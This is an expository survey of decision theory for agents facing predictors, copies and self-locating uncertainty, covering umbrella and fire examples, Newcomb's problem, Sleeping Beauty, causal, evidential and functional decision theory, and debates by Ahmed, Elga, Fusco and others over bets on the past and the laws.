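# Decision theory for choices among complete histories, with predictors, copies and uncertainty about one's own place

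## Histories, policies and self-location

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard answer is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This leaves open what the options are. An agent can compare single acts when it is about to act, using everything it has learned by then. It can also compare whole plans before it has learned anything, where each plan specifies what it would do in every situation it might meet. In most of ordinary life, the two comparisons lead to the same behaviour.

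They can lead to different behaviour if the world contains someone who predicts the agent, or a second agent who thinks exactly as it does. They can also do so if the agent loses its memory or has duplicates, because it may then know everything that happens in the world but not which point in that world it occupies. Philosophers have argued about predictors since Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969, and game theorists took up forgetful decision makers in the 1990s. Both subjects have since become part of agent foundations, which studies idealised reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

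### The model

A *complete history* is one full course of events, including everything the agent sees and does. The agent never sees all of it. Its *observation* is the part it sees before acting, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make (or a probability for each action, if the agent can randomise). The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent has before any observation. A *utility function* U assigns a number to each complete history. U depends only on the history, so anything the agent cares about must be part of the history, including small things such as the inconvenience of carrying something it didn't need.

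The prior and a policy π together fix how probable each history h is. The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h), summed over all complete histories h.

*Sequential Decisions* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023), a textbook treatment, calls a complete history a "possible world". A possible world satisfies a policy if every decision in it is the one the policy prescribes given what the agent knew at that point. The probability of such a world is the product of the probabilities of its chance events, each conditional on whatever it depends on. Worlds that contradict the policy have probability zero, so they add nothing to the policy's expected utility. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the same calculation for worlds with predictors and copies. The policy with the highest expected utility,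 as judged at the outset, is the *ex ante optimal policy*.

### An umbrella

A small example from Poole and Mackworth illustrates the formula. The chance of rain is 0.3, and the agent sees only a noisy forecast, not the weather itself. On days without rain, the forecast is sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1. On days with rain, these probabilities are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it is worth 20 if it stays dry and 70 if it rains. A policy specifies one of these two choices for each of the three forecasts, so there are eight policies.

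The policy "carry the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is compatible with six histories, one for each pairing of weather and forecast. A dry day with a sunny forecast has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and utility 100, so it contributes 49 to the sum. A dry day with a cloudy forecast contributes 14, and a dry day with a rainy forecast, when the agent carries the umbrella, contributes 1.4. Rain after a rainy forecast contributes 12.6. The two histories in which it rains and the agent has no umbrella contribute nothing. The total is 77, which is higher than the total for any of the other seven policies. Always leaving the umbrella scores 70, and always taking it scores 35.

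Now suppose the agent makes no plan. It waits for the forecast, updates its probability of rain by Bayes' rule, and picks the better act.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Chance of rain, given the forecast | Value of taking it | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 8% | 24.2 | 91.6 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 35% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | 72% | 56 | 28 |

It leaves the umbrella on sunny and cloudy forecasts and takes it on rainy ones, which is the same behaviour as the best plan. (The umbrella stays at home even at a 35% chance of rain because this agent dislikes carrying it on a dry day slightly more than getting wet.)

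The match is no accident of the numbers. Each history contains exactly one forecast, so the sum over histories splits into three groups, and the formula becomes

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × (expected utility of the act π prescribes for o, given o), summed over observations o.

The weights P(o) are the same for all eight policies, and what the agent does on a rainy forecast does not affect the sunny group. The total is therefore largest when the value within each group is largest, and an agent that updates and then picks the best act achieves this. An agent using *updateless choice*, which means carrying out the plan that is best by the prior without first discarding the histories its evidence rules out, would carry its umbrella on the same days.

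### What the agreement rests on

The argument assumes that the agent remembers what it knew earlier and that the rest of the world depends on its policy only through its acts.

Memory matters much more when an agent makes several decisions than when it makes only one. In another of Poole and Mackworth's examples, an agent may hear a report of people leaving a building. It can then check for smoke, which lowers utility by 20, and afterwards call the fire department, which lowers it by 200. Failing to call when there is a fire lowers it by 5,000. Even this small problem has 1,024 policies, but we can find the best one without listing them all by working backwards. We first find the best choice about calling for each thing the agent might know by then. We then replace that decision with the resulting values and move to the earlier choice about checking. The method assumes what Poole and Mackworth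 call a no-forgetting agent, which makes its decisions in a fixed order and at each decision remembers its earlier ones and all the information it had for them.

Suppose this agent forgets whether it went to look. It has not seen any smoke, but it might have looked and found none, or it might never have looked. How worried it should be therefore depends on its earlier rule for checking, and one can no longer work out the best rule for calling separately from the rule for checking. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall*. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) argues that the usual formal model becomes ambiguous when such forgetting is allowed. In a reply to their commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) listed questions that make no difference for an agent with perfect memory but may make a large difference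 for one without it, such as whether the agent plans in advance or decides only when it acts. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that in one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the decision maker will not want to stick to her best plan, although she learns nothing new and her preferences stay the same.

The other condition is easy to miss because ordinary examples satisfy it. The weather office does not consider who owns an umbrella, so each pairing of weather and forecast had the same probability under every policy. If a forecaster instead studied the agent and worded her forecast according to how she expected the agent to respond to each possible forecast, the weights P(o) would differ from policy to policy. A change in the agent's response to "rainy" might then alter how often it hears "sunny", and maximising within each group would no longer guarantee the largest total.

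### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's problem*, which Nozick named after the physicist William Newcomb, is the standard example of a world that depends on an agent's policy in some way other than through the agent's acts. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

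| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) and *evidential decision theory* (EDT) give opposite verdicts. CDT ranks acts by what they would cause, while EDT ranks them by how good the world probably is, given that the agent does them.

A causal decision theorist reasons that the $1,000,000 is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and that her choice can't change this. If p is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This is true for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. In David Lewis's general formulation, an agent lists the hypotheses about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts, and assigns each hypothesis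 a probability. She then averages each act's utility across the hypotheses, using the same probabilities for every act.

An evidential decision theorist conditions the probabilities on the act, since the act is evidence about the prediction. Cooper and colleagues give figures for a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.75 given one-boxing and 0.25 given two-boxing, so one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth $251,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore one-boxes, and with these prizes she would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

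The policy formula gives the same figures as EDT here. There is only one observation (two boxes on a table), so a policy is just "one-box" or "two-box". The history in which the box is full and the agent takes only that box has probability 0.75 under the one-boxing policy, and one-boxing is ex ante optimal. However, P(h | π) can mean either the probability of the history given that the agent has the policy, or the probability the history would have if the agent were caused to have the policy. Cooper and colleagues take the first, evidential reading. On the second, causal reading, the best plan depends on when the agent makes it and how the predictor works. If she predicts by watching the agent's plans form, planning early to one-box makes the box more likely to be full, so a causal decision theorist will make that plan. If she predicts from the agent's DNA at birth, any plan the agent makes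 comes too late to affect the prediction.

Philosophers still disagree about which act is rational. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up an unusual situation in which irrational people get the prize, and that each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Howard Sobel holds that this is true even if the predictor is certain to be right. Others think that a perfect predictor reduces the choice to $1,000,000 or $1,000, and that one-boxing is then plainly rational.

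One conciliatory position holds that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but irrational to one-box once the boxes are on the table. A causal decision theorist can accept both claims, but she then concedes that the best policy and the best act differ, and the remaining disagreement is over which of them the word "rational" should describe. Other theorists keep a roughly causal outlook but one-box because of what later writers call *functional dependence*. In the words of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Newcomb's Problem*, one should decide as though "choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm", which affects both the prediction and the act.

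These questions matter even though nobody has met such a predictor. A *Newcomb-like problem* arises whenever something outside the agent's causal reach depends on, or is evidence about, what the agent chooses. Two prisoners who think alike face one when each decides alone whether to inform on the other. So does a patient who enjoys a harmless habit that tends to go with an illness because both have the same underlying cause.

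### Sleeping Beauty

Failures of memory raise a different difficulty, which is first about belief and only then about choice. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, yet neither knows which of the two he is. They lack a *self-locating belief*, which is a belief about who, where or when one is within a history, as opposed to which history is actual.

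Such beliefs fit awkwardly with *conditionalization*, the usual rule for learning from evidence, under which an agent who becomes certain of something stays certain. The rule works for unchanging facts such as the atomic number of lead, but someone who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon should not still be certain of that at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending or supplementing, and surveys several rival proposals.

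Much of that work grew out of a puzzle that Adam Elga brought into philosophy in 2000. On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to Sleeping Beauty and put her to sleep. A fair coin toss determines how often they wake her. If the coin lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

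*Halfers* answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once however it landed, so on waking she seems to learn nothing about how it landed. *Thirders* answer 1/3 because she might be in any of three situations that she cannot tell apart (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails), and only one of them goes with heads.

Each answer follows from a general principle about observers. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) states both principles. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers in the actual world. Each world one might be in then keeps its ordinary probability, which is divided equally among the observers in it. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), one should reason as if drawn at random from all possible observers,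 weighted by the probability of their worlds. A world with twice as many observers in one's position therefore gets twice the weight. For Beauty, each awakening counts as an observer.

| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads overall | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

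(The names need some care in older writing. Armstrong notes that what he calls SIA is what Nick Bostrom, in his 2002 book on the subject, called SIA and SSA combined. SSA also requires a decision about who counts as a fellow observer, the "reference class". Here it is simply all of Beauty's awakenings in the experiment.)

The last row of the table is the most difficult for halfers who use SSA. Monday's events are the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the researchers could just as well toss it on Monday night. On these halfers' view, Beauty would then be two-thirds confident, when told that it is Monday, that a fair coin nobody has yet tossed will land heads. Thirders avoid this, but they have to explain why her credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking when she foresaw everything that has happened to her. According to Armstrong, many people want to answer 1/2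 both on waking and on hearing that it is Monday, but the standard rule for updating does not allow this. Some halfers keep both answers and reject the rule.

Counting results over many runs does not settle the question either. In a thousand runs there will be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so heads is the right guess at a third of the awakenings but in half of the runs. Deciding which count matters is the same problem as the original question. The puzzle also does not depend on drugs. In a variant called the incubator, nobody exists before the coin toss, which determines whether one person or two are created, in separate and identical rooms. Whoever wakes up there can give the same two answers.

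Despite this uncertainty, halfers and thirders agree that on Sunday each of the two complete histories, heads with one awakening and tails with two, has probability 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty can therefore calculate the expected utility of any policy without deciding which side is right. It is harder for her to reach the same advice once she is awake, because the step that worked in the umbrella case fails. Each umbrella history contained one forecast and one act, but the tails history contains the same observation twice, and Beauty follows the same rule both times. This is known as *absent-mindedness*. To choose the best act given that she is awake, she has to decide whether to count tails once or twice, and whether to assume that she does the same thing at her other awakening.

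That last question divides CDT from EDT, so the two disputes are linked. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally acts just as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA does. So Beauty's choices alone would not reveal whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

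## How an option is tied to a history with predictors and copies

The policy formula uses P(h | π), the probability of a history given a policy. Whether Beauty may assume that she does the same thing at both awakenings depends on how she interprets "given". The interpretation makes no difference in the umbrella example, because once the agent has heard the forecast, carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor adds to the evidence for it. When a history contains predictors or copies, "given" can mean at least three things, and the agent's best option may depend on which meaning is used.

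Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference between two of them with a Rolex. Someone who learns that she owns a Rolex should become more confident that she is rich, because the people who buy them are mostly rich. But buying one makes her poorer. The probability that she is rich therefore rises given the news that she has the watch, and falls given that she brings this about by buying it.

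The *evidential* reading treats an act as evidence about the state. "Given" then has its usual meaning in probability theory. The probability of a state given an act is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this fraction is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't do the act. It can also mislead an agent that is nearly certain. For example, a machine that would do the best act only if cosmic rays scrambled its circuits will treat doing that act as a sign of damage.

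The *causal* reading uses what the act would bring about. The Alignment Forum's page *Causal decision theories* explains the calculation with the Kennedy assassination. To work out what would have happened if Oswald had not fired, we keep the world as it was up to his decision, change only the decision, and run events forward. We can do the same on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects by cutting the arrows into the act, setting the act by hand, and following the arrows out of it. Whatever the act does not influence keeps its old probability.

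Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed the *functional* reading in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, much as 7 is the output of adding 3 and 4. The same function may run in several places, such as the agent's head, a copy's head and a predictor's simulation of the agent. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that the function outputs that option, then adjusts the history everywhere the function runs, along with whatever follows from that. The agent does not change a common cause that merely tends to accompany the choice.

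### A twin and a gene

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the causal reading differs from the other two. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, two deterministic agents who know they are identical play once, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Medical Newcomb cases replace the copy with a common cause. Suppose a gene causes an illness and also makes people more likely to drink strong tea, which is harmless. Eighty per cent of tea drinkers carry the gene, compared with 20% of abstainers. All carriers fall ill and nobody else does. For an agent who likes tea, drinking it has a utility of 1 and the illness has a utility of −10.

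In the table, p is the agent's probability that her twin cooperates and q is her probability that she carries the gene.

| Reading | Cooperate | Defect | Drink tea | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2p | 2p + 1 | 1 − 10q | −10q |
| Evidential | 2 | 1 | −7 | −2 |
| Functional | 2 | 1 | 1 − 10q | −10q |

A causal decision theorist defects and drinks the tea. Nothing she does now can change p or q, so these choices each get her 1 more than the alternative. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation is conclusive evidence that her twin cooperates too. She also gives up tea, because abstaining is evidence that she doesn't carry the gene. A functional decision theorist cooperates and drinks the tea. She and her twin run the same procedure, so if its output were different, both of them would act differently. Whether she carries the gene doesn't depend on that output,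 so q would stay the same.

### Dominance and average payoffs

Causal decision theorists rest their case on *dominance*. If one option has the better result under every state of the world that the agent cannot influence, she should take it. The argument is very strong in the medical case. A carrier gets −9 if she drinks tea and −10 if she doesn't, while anyone else gets 1 or 0, so it is hard to see what an abstainer thinks she is achieving. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, concludes from medical cases that the evidential method doesn't always work. (He thinks the causal method fails too, in a different set of examples due to Andy Egan.)

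Dominance applies to the twins in the same way, since defecting gains 1 whatever the other twin does. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce, accept this argument even when the other twin is a perfect copy. They object that it varies the agent's act while holding the other twin's constant, which is impossible if the twins are identical and deterministic, because one cannot then cooperate while the other defects. But Soares and Fallenstein grant that someone able to reprogram one twin after the copying should make it defect.

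The essay *Can you control the past?* describes the twins as having a kind of control without causation. An agent can instantly settle what appears on her twin's whiteboard, light-years away, by writing on her own.

The main argument for the evidential reading is that its followers do better on average. Twins who both cooperate get 2 each, while twins who both defect get 1 each. Cooperating can still be better when the copy is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's act 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. Cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the match rate is above 75%.

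But the same argument favours abstaining from tea. Abstainers average −2 and tea drinkers −7 because fewer abstainers carry the gene. Among both carriers and non-carriers, tea drinkers do better. A difference in averages is therefore a reason to act only if the agent's choice is connected to which group she is in, and the dispute is about what kind of connection is needed.

Evidential decision theorists have an answer called the *tickle defence*, which Ahmed discusses in a chapter on realistic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A gene presumably affects choices by affecting desires, and an agent can notice what she desires. Suppose that 90% of people who crave tea carry the gene, whether or not they give in to the craving. An agent who feels the craving already knows that she probably carries the gene, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Drinking is now worth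 1 − 9 = −8 to her and abstaining is worth −9, so she drinks the tea.

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case that this defence doesn't cover. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends the program a message asking for $100 million, but she sends it only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains all this.

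Given the message, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one. An evidential decision theorist would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Paying has the lower expected loss once the message has been read, but a much higher expected loss overall. A program that pays will receive the message 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is $100.2 million, including losses from scandals it gets no message about. A program that refuses receives the message only when the scandal is real, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

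Causal decision theorists are vulnerable to a different blackmailer. In this case, the researcher has a computer virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, but she would never have released it against a program that refuses.

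Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory gets both kinds of case right. Its followers do better than causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor works out what their decision procedure will do. They do better than evidential decision theorists in medical cases, because they don't give up a benefit just to get good news. They also refuse to pay either blackmailer, because the blackmailers' predictions depend on what their procedure outputs but the scandal doesn't.

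### What runs the same procedure, and what if it ran differently?

This advantage requires a fact about which things in the world run the agent's procedure. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is such a fact. He imagines two calculators, one familiar and one foreign, that behave alike except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the familiar one doesn't. They compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if the foreign convention is reversed. Nothing inside the machines determines which function the foreign one computes. In a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who is a slightly different kind of agent, whether to cooperate could then depend on a convention about how to describe the twin.

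MacAskill also points out that a predictor can be accurate without running anything like the agent's procedure, for example by checking for a trait that one-boxers tend to share. Functional decision theorists should then take both boxes, just as they drink the tea, even though the predictor is no less accurate. If her method changes by small steps from checking a trait to simulating the agent, their advice has to switch at some point from taking both boxes to taking one.

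Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant the theory to cover a family of proposals and left it vague partly on purpose. One way to make it more precise is to stop requiring identical procedures. Soares and Fallenstein speak more loosely of parts of the world that are *logically correlated* with the agent's act. They expect such correlation wherever others know something about how the agent decides and act on their predictions, as when programmers can predict their own program with 90% accuracy. Dependence would then come in degrees, and the sudden flip might disappear. But someone would have to say how to measure the degrees, and the functional reading would then require a new way to exclude the gene.

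Wolfgang Schwarz raised a different difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A deterministic procedure has exactly one output for a given problem, just as 3 and 4 have exactly one sum. If the output is in fact "defect", then supposing that it is "cooperate" resembles supposing that 3 and 4 make 8. We have no agreed account of what else would be true in that case, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Philosophers and computer scientists call such conditionals *logical counterfactuals* (or counterpossibles). Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general theory of them, and Soares and Fallenstein had already said the same about counterfactual reasoning in deterministic settings.

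Defenders answer that an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what her procedure will output, so each output is possible as far as she knows. Mathematicians likewise reason fruitfully about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false. This answer seems good enough for exact twins, since any sensible account will have their acts match. It helps much less with a partial copy, where the verdict depends on how far the supposed change spreads.

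Schwarz also doubted that the results are always attractive, even when the dependence is clear. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and used the same procedure. If the procedure's output were "no children", he would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So he has children. This reasoning gives weight to histories in which he was never born, although he can see that he was. An advocate has to defend that step separately.

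### Betting on the past

Causal decision theory, like functional decision theory, can require impossible suppositions. *Determinism* is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If determinism is true, two complete histories that differ in whether someone raises her arm today must also differ in the distant past, unless they have different laws. In a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz described the problem this creates for causal decision theorists, who compare options while holding fixed whatever the agent can't influence. The agent can't influence the past or the laws, but holding both fixed leaves her only one option.

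In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed turned the problem into a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Suzie must take one of them. She believes in determinism and also believes that she is free in the sense that matters for choice, a view philosophers call *soft determinism*.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day of 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

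If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this before she chooses. But a causal decision theorist takes Bet 1, because it pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and nothing she does can affect the state of the world ten million years ago.

Only two of the four cells belong to a complete history that obeys the actual laws. The policy formula sums over complete histories, so on the evidential reading it gives −$1 for Bet 1 and +$1 for Bet 2. Ahmed argues that the causal decision theorist isn't entitled to ignore the other two cells, because her method gives P the same probability whichever bet she considers. If she thinks P has any chance of being true, she has to give some weight to winning $10 with Bet 1.

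(It is less clear what a functional decision theorist should do. The ancient state and the laws logically imply what her procedure outputs, which favours Bet 2. But it would be a stretch to say that the particles of 10 million BC were running her procedure.)

Causal decision theorists have long accepted that they leave Newcomb's problem with less money when the predictor is infallible, and one might object that this case is the same. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even then, whereas everybody he has asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. That includes causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend Bet 1. He adds that believing in an infallible predictor is eccentric, unlike believing in soft determinism. His poll is informal, but few people on either side seem willing to defend taking the loss.

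Causal decision theorists could also say that if determinism is true, Suzie isn't choosing and needs no advice. Ahmed answers with a bet that involves only chance. The laws make some proposition Q about the past 20% likely if she takes the first option and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first option pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. The first is better by $2 either way, so a causal decision theorist takes it, although people who take it lose 20 cents on average and those who take the second gain 20 cents. But this reply weakens Ahmed's argument, because without the certainty of the deterministic case, the bet looks much more like an ordinary Newcomb problem, where two-boxers have less reason to be embarrassed.

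### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other bet concerns the laws themselves. In Williamson and Sandgren's version (*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, 2021), a scientist is almost certain that a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. She is finishing a paper in which she must either endorse or deny L. Being right is worth 1 to her, being wrong is worth 0, and she cares about nothing else. Obviously she should endorse L.

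Under the standard causal calculation, she may nevertheless deny L. The calculation relies on Lewis's account, on which, if someone had acted differently, history would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle", a local breach of the actual laws, would have made the person act otherwise. Suppose that L is true and the scientist is going to endorse it. Had she denied it, the past would have been the same and a law would have failed, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose that L is true and she is going to deny it. Had she endorsed it, L would again have been false, and she would have been wrong. So, on this calculation, she never does worse by denying L, however strong her evidence for it.

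Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, showed that replacing Lewis's account with a better one will not be enough. He considers a person who can raise her hand or keep it down, and who thinks that a deterministic theory D is more likely true than not. She faces one of two problems:

- In *Betting on the Laws*, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about being right.
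- In *Newcomb on the Past*, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. H being true is worth M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a smaller amount T.

A causal decision theorist will want to raise her hand in Betting on the Laws but keep it down in Newcomb on the Past, since keeping it down gains T whether or not H is true. Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it works by supposing that the agent takes an option, adjusting her probabilities to fit, and averaging the values of the results. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT all work this way.

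The proof uses only four probabilities. On the supposition that she raises her hand, let a be the probability that H and D are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D false. On the supposition that she keeps it down, let d be the probability that H is true and D false, and f the probability that both are false. If D is true, her hand goes up exactly when H is true. So if she raises her hand, D can't be true while H is false, and if she keeps it down, D and H can't both be true.

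1. Raising her hand is the better bet on the laws only if a > d + f.
2. Keeping it down is the better choice in Newcomb on the Past, however large M is compared with T, only if a + b ≤ d. Otherwise a large enough M would outweigh T.
3. Together these give a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a, so a would have to be greater than itself.

For example, suppose D is 90% likely whether or not she raises her hand. Then H must be at least 90% likely on the supposition that she raises it, because D and her raising it together imply H, but can be at most 10% likely on the supposition that she keeps it down. So H, a claim about 1900, cannot have the same probability on both suppositions. Elga proves that this happens whenever D is more than 50% likely.

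Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, doesn't choose among the ways out. One way out is to let the past vary. Cian Dorr has argued that in a deterministic world, the remote past would have been very slightly different if we had acted differently. Schwarz observes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that a decision theory built on Dorr's view gives Ahmed's answers on these bets. Williamson and Sandgren object that letting the past vary only moves the problem from the laws to the past. A scientist might have excellent evidence that the universe was once in some particular state, and if her acts can make the past different, she may deny that it was in that state as freely as the other scientist denied L.

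Others want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) offers a theory of counterfactuals on which neither would have been different had the agent chosen otherwise. *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (McNamara) lets the context of a decision affect how we should evaluate it. Elga had considered an approach of this kind, on which the agent holds the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past, but he worried about choices that combine the two.

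### Fusco's defence

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it shows causal decision theorists to be mistaken. Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both problems. She argues that these probabilities can start out the same and then diverge, because a deliberating agent gets evidence about what she will do, which is also evidence about what a predictor has predicted. In these problems the laws play the role of the predictor.

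Her example is a man who lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left him $10 in Hoboken if she expected him to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to go. He begins 75% confident that he will stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 to him and going is worth $3.75, so he leans towards staying. This makes him more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and he leans further that way until he is certain he will stay.

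In a different problem, a predictor has paid $20 into his bank account if she expected him to stay at home, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she expected. He takes the bus because this gains him $5 in either case, and on the way he becomes certain that the $20 isn't in his account. He started both problems with the same probabilities, but he stayed at home in the earlier one and went to Secaucus in this one. Each choice was best by the probabilities he finished with.

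Fusco says the same about Elga's agent. When the agent bets on the laws, she can become confident that she will raise her hand and therefore that H is true. In Newcomb on the Past, she becomes confident that she will keep her hand down and that H is false. The proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but the agent doesn't need to have the same probabilities in both problems.

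Fusco replies that an agent who faces both problems at once has a new problem with its own payoffs. Suppose keeping her hand down earns $1,000 and a correct bet on D earns $2,000. Keeping it down no longer dominates, because raising it is better if D is true. If a correct bet earns only $100, keeping it down dominates again and she should do that.

Philosophers disagree about how deliberation should go. In Brian Skyrms's model, an agent shifts towards whatever looks better than her current inclinations, and the man stays in Hoboken. Fusco prefers a more permissive rule, on which an option is acceptable if it still looks best once the agent is nearly certain of taking it. Under this rule, going to Secaucus for the $15 is also acceptable.

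Fusco's defence answers the proof with the four numbers, but it doesn't remove the other conflict, because that conflict arises within a single set of probabilities. If Elga's agent still thinks D more likely than not at the end of her deliberation, she can't treat both the past and the laws as independent of what she does. Fusco leaves open which of the two would have been different, on the grounds that her agent doesn't need to know this to choose.

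### Keeping to the laws

Williamson and Sandgren think that causal decision theorists should calculate with L and not-L as the two states of the world. If the scientist is 99% confident in L, endorsing it is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Their justification requires that L would still have held if she had acted differently.

They offer two ways to secure it. The first is to allow *impossible worlds* into the theory of counterfactuals. The closest alternative to the actual history then has the same past and laws, but the agent does something they rule out. Apart from that impossibility, events unfold as normally as they can. The second is to read the bet as being about the actual world in particular. If the laws hold in the actual world, then it is true in any alternative history that they hold in the actual world, even if that history breaks them. A critic can insist that the bet is not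 about the actual world in particular, but Williamson and Sandgren reply that the states would then depend on the agent's act, so the case would not be a proper decision problem.

Surprisingly, this defence of CDT relies on impossible worlds, which are histories that contradict their own laws. Schwarz found something similar hard to accept in functional decision theory, but the impossibility here is physical and doesn't require anyone to imagine different arithmetic.

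Sandgren and Williamson (2020) make a separate proposal for bets on the past in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. They motivate it with Simone, who can accept a bet on a proposition about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false, and she is 99% confident that it is true. But she also knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't accept the bet. The ordinary causal calculation values the bet at almost $9,900, even though if she accepts, the proposition is false and she loses $10.

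Their *Selective Causal Decision Theory* adds a step before the usual calculation. For each option, the agent discards the states in which taking it would break the laws, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to one. Simone's bet is then worth −$10. In Ahmed's case, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth +$1, so Suzie takes Bet 2. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, no outcome would break a law, so the added step changes nothing and the agent takes both boxes.

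Joyce would rather say that Suzie faces no real decision, since each state in her table leaves her only one act. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case with three options and three possible states, where each state rules out a different option. The first option is worth 100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other two is worth 10 in both states that allow it. Every state leaves a choice between two options, so this looks like a real decision, and it would be absurd to choose the first option for the sake of the 100.

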